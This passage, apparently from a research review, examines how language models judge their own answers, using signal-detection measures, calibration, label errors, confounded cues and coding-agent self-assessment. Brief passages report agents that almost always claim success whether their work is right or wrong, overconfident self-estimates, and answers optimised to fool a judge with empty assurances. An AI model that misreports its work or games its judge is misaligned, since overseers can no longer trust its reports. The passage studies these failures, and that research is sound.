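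Changing the prompt can shift the criterion, c, substantially. *Represented but misread* (2026) had models judge whether texts were written by AI, and raised the share of AI texts stated in the prompt from 20% to 80%. On average, c changed by 1.19 and d′ by only 0.14. In 24 of the 72 comparisons, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same label regardless of the stated share. The task was not self-evaluation, but the result is a reason to treat a published c as describing a model with a particular prompt.

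The criterion also depends on which wrong answers a model is given. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write plausible wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions. Gemma approved 31% of these, compared with 59% of its own wrong answers to the same questions, and c moved from −1.14 to −0.78. Gemma still approved at least 97% of right answers, so its threshold had hardly moved relative to them, and the change in c is not good evidence of a weaker bias towards "yes". The midpoint moved because the planted answers were easier to reject than Gemma's own errors, which shifted the curve for wrong answers.

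Both formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on the log-probabilities of four small models from 2023 and 2024. The ratio of the two widths, which would be 1 if the assumption held, ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. The assumption can't be tested with yes-or-no verdicts, because they provide only two approval rates, and calculating d′ and c uses both.

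### Degrees of confidence

A model that states its confidence as a number leaves the choice of threshold to the researcher. Lowering the threshold raises both the true and the false positive rate. If one plots the first against the second for every possible threshold, the result is a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The same number has a simpler meaning:

AUROC = P(a right answer scores higher than a wrong one) + ½ × P(they tie)

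Suppose a model assigns confidences of 90%, 80% and 60% to three right answers, and 70% and 50% to two wrong ones. There are six ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

For Gemma's trivia answers, verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and log-probability had an AUROC of 0.76. The same formula gives Gemma's yes-or-no verdicts an AUROC of (0.98 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.65. This is lower partly because both answers get the same verdict in about two thirds of the pairs, and each tie counts as half.

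A high AUROC can come entirely from differences between questions. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the easy question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the hard question is right, and all ten get a score of 0. Across the twenty answers, the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, so the score can't help anyone choose among answers to the same question.

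The example also shows a weakness in verifier gain. A checker that approved answers with a score of 1 and rejected the rest would have a precision of 90%. Only half of all the answers are right, so its gain would be 40 points. But drawing new answers until the checker approved one would not improve accuracy on either question, because it would accept the first answer to the easy question, which has a 90% chance of being right, and reject every answer to the hard one.

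Zhou and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in five open reasoning models on mathematics and science questions. They measured a model's certainty from the probabilities of the tokens it generated. For every model and every version of the measure, certainty better predicted which questions a model tended to get right than which of its answers to a single question were right. For one model, GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was almost useless for distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Kumaran and colleagues collected one answer per question for their main results, so an AUROC of 0.74 could reflect an ability to identify hard questions, wrong answers, or both.

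AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it ignores whether a stated 90% means 90%. Calibration error measures that. The usual version, expected calibration error or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The measured calibration error depends on where the confidence bins begin and end. If a bin contains both overconfident and underconfident answers, their errors can cancel out.

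The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, so a model can have one without the other. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. The first assigns 80% confidence to every answer, so it is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The second assigns 99% to 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 90% to the other 40, of which 26 are right. It is overconfident in both groups, but its confidence is higher in the group where it is more accurate. A researcher can then rescale its confidence to match the actual success rates, replacing 99% with 90% and 90% with 65%.

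| | Always 80% | 99% or 90% | Rescaled to 90% or 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.154 | 0 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.145 |

The model that always assigns 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help find the 20 errors. Rescaling removes the other model's calibration error but adds no information about which answers are right, and its AUROC doesn't change because the answers stay in the same order.

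The Brier score mixes the two properties. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it breaks down into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, where resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the average. In the example, uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.160 for both models. Resolution improves the informative model's score by 0.015, but poor calibration worsens it by 0.030, so it scores worse than the uninformative model before rescaling and better afterwards.

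Gemma's results show the same split on a smaller scale. Its log-probabilities separated right from wrong answers slightly better than its verbal confidence did, but had a higher calibration error (0.20 against 0.13). Its log-probabilities are therefore more useful for ranking answers, and its verbal confidence for estimating the probability that an answer is right.

Developers rarely publish figures of either kind. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) checked technical reports and model cards for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want every benchmark score to be reported with a calibration result. Expected calibration error (ECE) alone would be a poor choice because, as they point out, a model can bring it close to zero by always giving its average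 accuracy as its confidence.

### Errors in the answer key

These measures depend on accurate labels of which answers are right or wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine 308 apparent errors by a frontier model on six benchmarks. The physicists blamed the question or its reference answer in 194 cases, the grader in 95 and the model in only 19. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

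A model that approved such an answer would be scored as missing an error. The audit mostly covered questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so the proportions don't apply to whole benchmarks. But as models make fewer real mistakes, errors in an unchanged key make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes.

In the trivia study, GPT-4o graded Gemma's answers, and its grades agreed with simple text matching on 93.2% of them. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the grader introduced no systematic bias. But the two methods disagreed on about 490 answers, which is a lot compared with the 1,764 that GPT-4o marked wrong. Text matching probably caused many of the disagreements, since it rejects right answers in unexpected wording, but we can't confirm this from the agreement rate alone. If a fifth of the answers marked wrong were in fact right, and Gemma approved 98%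 of those, Gemma's approval rate for its real errors would be about 61% instead of 68%.

Label errors do more damage when they favour one kind of answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random errors pull AUROC towards 0.5 without systematically favouring any confidence measure, while errors that depend on answer length do favour some measures. The probability of a whole answer tends to fall with each added token, and graders that count overlapping words often give long answers lower scores too. Long answers can therefore get both low confidence and low grades whether or not they are true. With such graders, answer length alone was competitive with real confidence measures, but it ranked last when language models did the grading.

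Correcting a bias of this kind overturned one of Cacioli's own findings. Two earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. But the scoring program often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence, missing 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. With corrected labels, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points, and its confidence fell from the most informative of the four models to the third most informative. The rankings by accuracy and by informativeness were no longer exact opposites.

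Incorrect labels can also undermine recalibration, because the rescaling is fitted to labelled answers. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, chose rules for adjusting confidence using labels from exact text matching, which marked 42% of the right answers in their test as wrong. The chosen rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 when measured with those labels, but worsened it by 0.103 when measured with human labels on the same 141 answers. With a threshold of 80%, the adjusted confidence rejected 57 more right answers per 100 and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was much smaller on a new set of questions, where it may have been due to chance.

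Using a language model as the grader avoids many of these failures, but the grader makes errors of its own. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates on a sample that people have also graded, then uses them to correct the measured accuracy. For example, if a grader passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a model that is right half the time will appear to be right 57.5% of the time. The correction recovers the 50%, but it doesn't identify which answers were mislabelled, so it can't fix an AUROC calculated from the grader's labels.

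A grader may also share the mistakes of the model it grades. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* tested eleven small models and treated the answers of a group of larger models as correct. If the larger models make the same mistake as a small one, and the small model judges its own answer correct, the study counts that judgment as accurate.

Models can also learn a benchmark's answer key, including its mistakes. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that benchmark creators copy labels from older benchmarks without checking them. Land also tested reward models, which score responses during training. One agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land had detected, while similar models agreed with 38%, which suggests that the first model may have been trained on the benchmark. A model that judged its own answers this way would look accurate because its judgments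 matched the answer key, even where the key was wrong.

### Identical scores from different cues

Every measure in this section uses only the model's verdict or confidence and whether the answer was right, so even with perfect labels, these measures would not show what a verdict depends on.

A checker could match Gemma's scores without using the answer at all. Suppose it outputs "yes" if the question is about something famous and "no" otherwise, and that 740 of Gemma's 755 right answers and 167 of its 245 wrong ones are to questions about famous things. The checker would then reproduce the first table in this section exactly, with the same accuracy, precision, gain, d′ and c as Gemma. Even an AUROC of 1 would not rule out this method, because the checker would reach it if every right answer were to a question about something famous and every wrong one to a question about something obscure.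 It would still approve any wrong answer to a question about a famous person such as Napoleon.

When Kumaran and colleagues kept the questions but substituted answers from unrelated subjects, Gemma approved only 2% of those answers, so its verdicts don't depend on the question alone. No score calculated from the original verdicts could have shown this. But the result doesn't show that Gemma knew the correct answers, since it could have rejected the name of a river as the answer to a question about a composer without knowing who the composer was.

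## How a test can separate truth from a correlated cue

A checker that judged answers by how famous their subjects were could match Gemma's scores, because famous subjects and right answers mostly went together. Statisticians call this an identification problem. When two explanations predict the same verdicts, collecting more verdicts of the same kind can't show which is correct.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, and the neatness of the working points to the right verdict on 900 of them. The other 100 are conflict cases, where the working is neat but the answer is wrong, or the working is messy but the answer is right. One judge goes only by neatness. Another checks the answer itself but gets a random 10% of its verdicts wrong. A third tosses a coin each time to decide which of these methods to use. On average, they get this many verdicts right:

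| | 900 ordinary cases | 100 conflict cases | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by neatness | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 (90%) |
| Checks the answer, with 10% random error | 810 (90%) | 90 (90%) | 900 (90%) |
| Tosses a coin | 855 (95%) | 45 (45%) | 900 (90%) |

Any other mixture of the two methods would also average 900, so overall accuracy doesn't show how much a judge relies on neatness. The conflict cases do, but a random sample of only 20 answers has a 12% chance of containing none.

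Sometimes there are no conflict cases. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) uses the term "perfect aliasing" for probes that researchers fit only on examples where the model outputs the correct answer. Those examples can't be used to separate what is correct from what the model outputs.

### Conflict cases

A test needs both kinds of conflict case. If all 100 were neat wrong answers, a judge that rejected everything would score 100%.

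A low score may also mean that the judge can't determine the answer. A judge that can't do the sum has little but neatness to go on, so it is sensible for it to follow a cue that is right 90% of the time. An experimenter needs separate evidence that the judge can find the right answer to show that it relies on the cue when it could do better. Bertolazzi and colleagues had such evidence, because their small models approved errors in sums that they computed correctly every time.

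Researchers usually have to select conflict cases, and the selection makes them unrepresentative. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for answers where a model's verdict and the answer key disagreed. Lu drew eight answers to each question and kept a question only if it had a right and a wrong answer and the model was at least 70% sure of its verdict on both. This method produced hundreds of conflict cases for most models but, as Lu notes, can't show how common they are in ordinary output.

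How often the cue conflicts with the truth matters a great deal to a user. A judge that is right on 98% of ordinary cases and 40% of conflict cases is right 97.4% of the time if conflicts make up 1% of answers, and 92.2% if they make up 10%.

### Benchmarks that leak the answer

Test writers can introduce a proxy by accident. TruthfulQA, a widely used benchmark about common misconceptions, pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell the true answers from the false ones without seeing the questions. It used only six features: whether the answer opened with a negation, how many negations it contained, how much it hedged, its length, its average word length, and how varied its words were. On pairs outside its training data, it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, with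 an AUROC of 0.715.

Most of the predictive power came from negation. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the negation features, the AUROC fell to 0.592. Some of this pattern is natural, since the truthful reply to a question about a myth is often a denial. But a model that had only learned to prefer denials would still get a score that overstated its ability to tell true answers from false ones.

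The features have to be this crude for the result to count as a leak, because a count of negations can't encode knowledge of what is true. Namjoo and colleagues mention a small language model that other researchers had trained to choose answers without seeing the questions. It reached 83% accuracy, but it may have used real knowledge, since "you grow watermelons in your stomach" is recognisably false whatever the question was.

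The same six features also predicted the labels on several of the 13 other benchmarks in the audit. The leak was largest in HaluEval QA (AUROC 0.973), because its made-up answers averaged 11.2 words and its accurate ones averaged 2.3. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA. PIQA had almost no leak (0.509).

Namjoo and colleagues then had a language model write 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answers were long, hedged and opened with a negation, while the true ones were short, plain assertions. The six-feature classifier got every pair wrong, just as the judge that relies on neatness fails every conflict case. Classifiers trained on the internal representations of nine pretrained models did better, but several fell below chance. The Llama-3.2-3B classifier picked the true answer in 26.7% of the reversed pairs, compared with 63.4% of pairs written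 neither to follow nor to reverse the cues.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most reinforced the cues, which left 476 pairs and an AUROC of 0.528. Training on the cleaned set raised the Llama classifier's score on the reversed pairs to 45.0%, still below chance. The cleaning also changed the mix of topics, because it kept 78 of the 100 questions in the general misconceptions category but only 6 of the 22 about superstitions. It did not remove cues outside the list of six. They warn that richer features may reveal more leakage, and that a test of answers alone can miss a cue that depends on the question and answer together.

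### Holding the wording or the truth fixed

An experimenter can remove many cues at once without having to list them. Take the questions 14 × 14 and 13 × 15, and the answers 196 and 195:

| | Answer: 196 | Answer: 195 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 × 14 | right | wrong |
| 13 × 15 | wrong | right |

A judge that used only the question, or only the answer, would score 50% on these four combinations. It could still use cues in how the two are paired. For example, it could go by familiarity, because "14 × 14 = 196" is common text and "14 × 14 = 195" is not. Using 4,817 × 362 would largely remove that cue, since neither the correct equation nor a slightly wrong one is likely to be familiar. But the multiplication is harder, so any failure would be more likely to come from an inability to work out the product.

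The reverse design changes the wording but keeps the truth fixed, so a verdict that tracks truth should stay the same. The result can depend on how much the wording changes. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a probe's AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded questions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe still reached 0.926 on reworded answers, but this was a much weaker test because the rewording only added openings such as "Simply put". *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) changes the wording more gradually, making statements less and less like the text that models saw in training.

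Rewording can also change what a sentence claims. An early prompt for Namjoo and colleagues' reversed pairs often turned false answers into true ones, because the added negation denied the myth. Even after they rewrote the prompt, a checking model flagged 40 of 111 false answers for drifting from the original claim. One rewrite changed the claim that Napoleon was extremely short to the claim that no soldier was shorter. They kept the 40 after checking the labels against written sources. That check supports the labels, but some rewrites still changed the meaning as well as the wording.

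### The same error from a different author

A matched control keeps the answer the same and changes something that doesn't affect whether it is true. Tsui, for example, moved errors between the user's turn and the model's. If a model corrects an error in one place but not the other, ignorance can't explain the failure.

Such a comparison can mislead if it includes only errors, because a model that doubted everything users wrote would also seem better at catching users' errors. Tsui partly avoided this problem by counting only cases where the model then reached the right answer, which takes more than doubt. But the turn's label and position in the conversation always changed together, so the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

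Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones, as they were for Gemma. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and these are the errors they could recognise but had let stand. The rest are ambiguous, since a model may have missed them both times because it didn't know they were errors.

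### Comparison with an outside observer

A model has privileged access if it has information about its answers that an observer of the same text lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a language model that could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, without privileged access. Another model could identify the setting just as well from the same prompt and text. The reports also followed the text when it was misleading, since a model that had to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting.

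The usual test, as in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), is to train a second model, the observer, on the same data about the first model's behaviour and compare the two models' predictions. A weak observer can make the first model seem to have private information, while a strong one can hide a real advantage.

Models also tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of small models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. An observer model could therefore judge another model's factual answers correctly about 80% of the time just by reporting whether its own answer was right. It would be wrong on all the remaining questions.

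Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested their probes on the questions where two models differed. They still trained the probes on all questions, because a probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the observer's result. The subset has the usual weakness of conflict cases. It consists largely of borderline questions, on which correctness is harder to predict.

Neither result would settle whether a model's verdict tracks truth. A model can check 14 × 14 by recalculating it, as anyone could, without any private information. And a model's private information may reflect only how familiar the subject is.

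### Transfer to a new domain

A cue specific to one set of examples should stop working on another. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) re-examined published truth probes on two sets of statements comparing the sizes of numbers. Patterns of letters and words, without any model activations, predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether those statements were true. When Garg tested the same patterns on statements about Spanish–English translations, their accuracy fell to 49%, while the published probes reached 97%.

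Garg reads such a score against a floor, which is what simple features of the text can achieve, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score:

share of headroom = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

A score of 97% on the number statements would have meant almost nothing, because the floor there was just as high.

If a probe trained in one subject also works in another, it isn't relying only on cues specific to the first, but it may still be relying on a proxy present in both. A model's confidence in its answers, for example, is available in both arithmetic and translation, and Lu warns that successful transfer alone does not show that a probe is detecting correctness. Failure to transfer is also inconclusive, since a model might use a different valid method to check its answers in each subject.

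### Uncertainty scores as proxies

Many methods for catching wrong answers rely on scores that come from the model's behaviour, such as how probable it found its own words. Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, call these scores imperfect proxies for truth, and use "proxy failure" for cases where they stop separating right answers from wrong ones. They tested ten scores on small models. The table gives the AUROC of three of them on general trivia (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and questions about obscure subjects (PopQA):

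| Score | Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | Qwen-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | Qwen-3-4B | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Verbal confidence | Qwen-3-4B | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| | Ministral-3-8B | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
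| | Gemma-2-9B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.48 |

P(True) was useless on the science questions for all three models but fairly good on the obscure subjects. On PopQA, Qwen assigned the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in about two thirds of pairs. Testing answer probability only on trivia would not have revealed this.

Srey and colleagues explain that this can happen when a model commits to a wrong idea at a single point and then continues fluently, so that nearly all its words are as predictable as those of a right answer. In the 14 × 14 example, the "57" may be the only part that looks uncertain.

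They also prove a limit on how well such a score can do:

|AUROC − ½| ≤ √( I / (2p(1 − p)) )

Here p is the share of answers that are right, and I is the mutual information between the score and correctness, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If half the answers are right, I can be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. A score with an I of 0.01 would then have an AUROC of at most 0.5 + √0.02, or about 0.64. This limit doesn't depend on where the information comes from. In the example of 1,000 answers, neatness is highly informative about correctness overall, but it fails on every conflict case.

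To fix this, they trained a small network on labelled answers to convert each score into a probability of being right. This raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.33 to 0.69, because the network could learn that answers with a high probability were more likely to be wrong on those questions. When they trained the network on one set of questions and tested it on another, calibration still improved, but the average AUROC hardly changed. The converted score is still a proxy, and its link to correctness has to be learned again when the questions change.

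### Intervening on activations

If altering a pattern in the activations changes the model's verdict on an answer, the pattern has some influence on the verdict. But the alteration may be making the model more likely to say "no" to any question, rather than changing its estimate that this answer is right. An experimenter can check for this by asking an unrelated question, such as whether Paris is in France, during the same intervention.

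Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found a similar ambiguity in experiments where models had to detect changes to their own activations. The activations in each trial were either normal or altered, so "my activations were intervened on" and "my current state is unusual" were true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards an idea, and four open models often reported these as interventions too. Without the added trials, sensitivity to anything unusual would have looked like self-knowledge.

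### Optimising answers against the judge

All these designs depend on someone thinking of a suitable cue or comparison, but optimisation can find weaknesses that nobody thought of. The experimenter searches for answers that the judge approves, or trains a model to produce them, and measures their correctness separately. If approval rises while correctness falls, the judge is responding to something other than correctness. Rentschler and Roberts's training run worked this way, although they ran it to improve the model rather than to test the judge.

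A long enough search will find a wrong answer that almost any judge approves. If a judge approves one wrong answer in 1,000, a search through 1,000 independent wrong answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one that it approves (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). The judge's errors might be random rather than caused by a proxy. To identify a proxy, the experimenter must find a feature that the approved wrong answers share, such as the empty assurances in Rentschler and Roberts's case, and then test that feature on new answers. If the search finds nothing, the judge may be sound, or the search may have been too weak.

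## How well models judge their own answers in practice

Early tests of self-evaluation gave encouraging results. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured P(True) for four models trained only to predict text, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered trivia questions, arithmetic problems, school mathematics problems and programming tasks, then judged their own answers. Larger models judged better on almost every task. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were more accurate than answers overall, and this gap widened as models grew, which suggested that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

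P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples of the judging task, P(True) was close to 50% for typical answers and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration more than discrimination, so the examples seem to have taught the models how to use the probability scale more than how to spot errors.

The models tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which made their errors harder to catch. This can happen without any bias towards their own work, because a model usually writes answers to which it assigns high probability, and it would often have trouble rejecting the same errors whoever had written them. Smaller models' answers were easier to judge for models of every size, presumably because smaller models make cruder mistakes.

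Models judge an answer better when shown five of their own attempts at the question, possibly because the attempts show which answer they give most often. In one example, the question is who was the third president of the United States, the attempts are James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the model has to judge the answer "James Monroe". The list also brings up alternatives, but a model could do well just by approving the most frequent answer. Long answers rarely repeat word for word, which may be why the gain was smaller for them.

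Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. The largest model, trained on trivia, achieved an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions and 0.93 on arithmetic, but only 0.62 on school mathematics problems. A model can therefore estimate its chances fairly well in some subjects, perhaps by judging how hard the question would be for anyone.

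Since then, models have learned to reason at length before answering. Many of their answers are now larger pieces of work, such as a change to several files of a program, which are harder to judge than a short factual answer like the name of a president.

### Estimates before, during and after a coding task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three agents 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. A separate agent running on the same model then estimated the chance that the work would succeed.

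Before the first agent started, this second agent saw the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw what the first agent had done after a quarter, a half and three quarters of its steps. After the work, it saw the task and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). It could read files but not run the program or its tests. In another version, the prompt told it to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

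| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

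The estimates after the work were two to three and a half times too high, and they barely separated patches that worked from patches that failed. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70 for GPT and from 0.42 to 0.67 for Claude, so both include chance (0.5). These estimates had Brier scores of 0.40, 0.65 and 0.36, much worse than the 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 that would result from giving each agent's success rate as the estimate for every task.

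For all three models, AUROC was lower when an agent reviewed the patch after the work than when an agent made an estimate beforehand, even though the reviewing agent had the same task description and could also see the patch. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would expect.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch shifts attention from how hard the task is to how plausible the patch looks. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without being able to look it up. Afterward, the reviewer found the logic sound and raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A reviewer who can't look up the name is no better able to tell whether it is right once it appears in the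 code, but code with a specific name looks less risky than a name still to be found.

Kadavath and colleagues' observation probably applies here too, since a model that wrote a patch because it seemed right is likely to judge it correct on a second reading. A preference for its own work can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini's estimates were even higher for GPT's patches than for its own.

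Confidence fell during the work. Claude's average estimate went from 58% to 37% to 17%, and it dropped slightly more in runs that succeeded (46 points) than in runs that failed (38 points). Gemini was a partial exception, since its estimates became better at separating successful runs from failed ones, with AUROC rising from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the later two.

Claude's average estimate was 17% when it saw three quarters of the work and 61% when it saw only the finished patch. The estimate may have risen because the patch left out the false starts and error messages in the record of the work, or because the prompt used during the work asked about signs of confusion. The rise had little to do with correctness, since the AUROC was 0.52 at the last checkpoint and 0.55 after the work, where 0.5 is chance.

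### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The estimates had been too high, so an equal drop for good and bad patches would improve calibration but not the reviewer's ability to tell good patches from bad ones. That ability would improve if the estimates fell further for bad patches than for good ones.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 for patches that failed, so it became more cautious but hardly better at telling them apart. Its calibration error dropped from 0.42 to 0.30, but Kaddour and colleagues reduced it to 0.01 by rescaling the original estimates, without a second review. Because those estimates contained almost no information, rescaling gave nearly every task the average success rate, so the low error is not evidence that GPT could recognize working patches.

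For the other two models, the estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, by 18 points versus 5 for Gemini and 16 versus 8 for Claude, which raised their AUROC. With only 22 successes for Gemini and 27 for Claude, chance could still account for either result.

A patch to the library catalogue OpenLibrary shows what a real gain would look like. The patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer judged this a sensible one-line change and gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the code further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave 25%. The patch did fail, and the lower estimate was based on what the program would do with the data.

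The search for bugs also took about 23 steps per task, compared with 13 for an ordinary review, so some of the improvement may come from the extra work rather than the instruction to look for bugs. A fairer comparison would give both reviews the same number of steps.

### Checks that run the work

Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read code, while most agents can also run it. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that each attempted 89 tasks three times through a command line. Language models read the record of each run and marked when the agent first had a complete solution. Luo and colleagues then recreated the solution as it stood at that point and ran the benchmark's official test on it, to see whether it was right before the agent began to check it.

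In one task, the agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m = m + n. Its first proof had a mistake in the base case. The agent ran the proof checker, read the error message and rewrote the faulty step, and the revised proof passed.

The agents checked 99.5% of complete solutions in some way, although their basic instructions did not tell them to. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time. But the checks caught only 61% of wrong solutions. Solutions that passed were right 52% of the time, compared with 32% for first solutions, so a pass raised the chance that a solution was right by about 20 points.

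| | First solutions right | Wrong solutions exposed | Right after a pass | Exposed errors repaired | Final solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12% | 70% | 30% | 24% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49% | 50% | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49% | 58% | 67% | 71% | 78% |
| Average of all ten | 32% | 61% | 52% | 49% | 57% |

The small Qwen model exposed a larger share of its errors than GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 did, but this doesn't show that it checks better. Each model checked its own solutions, and a weak model probably makes more errors that any check would reveal, such as a program that doesn't run. Comparing the models as checkers would require giving them all the same wrong solutions.

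The 61% probably overstates how many errors the agents noticed at this stage, because the labelling rules counted an error as exposed if a check's output plainly contradicted the task, even when the agent overlooked the contradiction at first. But the figure covers only the first round of checks, and later rounds may have exposed more errors.

Much of the difficulty in checking one's own work is choosing a check that would fail if the work were wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten coding models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, and found that 59% of the failures that ended a first attempt came after a clean run of local tests. The share ranged from 47% to 77% across models. Passing tests is still some evidence of success, since successful work presumably passes them more often, but an agent can run its tests honestly, see them all pass and still be wrong. Submitting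 the work is even weaker evidence. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found that how often agents submitted a patch did not track how often their patches fixed the problem.

Some mistakes produce no error message. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. It almost always reported success, whether its solution was optimal, poor or wrong. A misspelt field name stopped the code with an error, but breaking company policy did not. In one run, the agent decided without evidence that damaged LED boards had to go in the fridge, and the software returned no error. The paper suggests that training on code teaches agents to treat a task as complete once the code runs, but it does not test this explanation.

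When agents can observe the result of their work, they can judge it more accurately afterwards than they predict it beforehand. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), agents carrying out physical tasks began by predicting near-complete success, lowered their forecasts towards the actual outcome as they went, and were more accurate when they assessed the work at the end. Kaddour and colleagues' AUROCs show the opposite pattern. A plausible reason is that an agent can see whether an object is in the right place, but can't see from a patch whether the program will work. High accuracy in progress reports can be misleading early in a task, though, because an agent can be right about most requirements by saying that it has met none of them.

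### Detecting, locating and repairing errors

Luo and colleagues' agents used the computer's output to improve their accuracy by 25 points between their first complete solution and their last. A model that reconsiders an answer without new evidence has only its own judgment to guide it. In research up to 2024, models often made their reasoning worse by revising it this way. They could fix mistakes that someone else pointed out, but had trouble finding them on their own.

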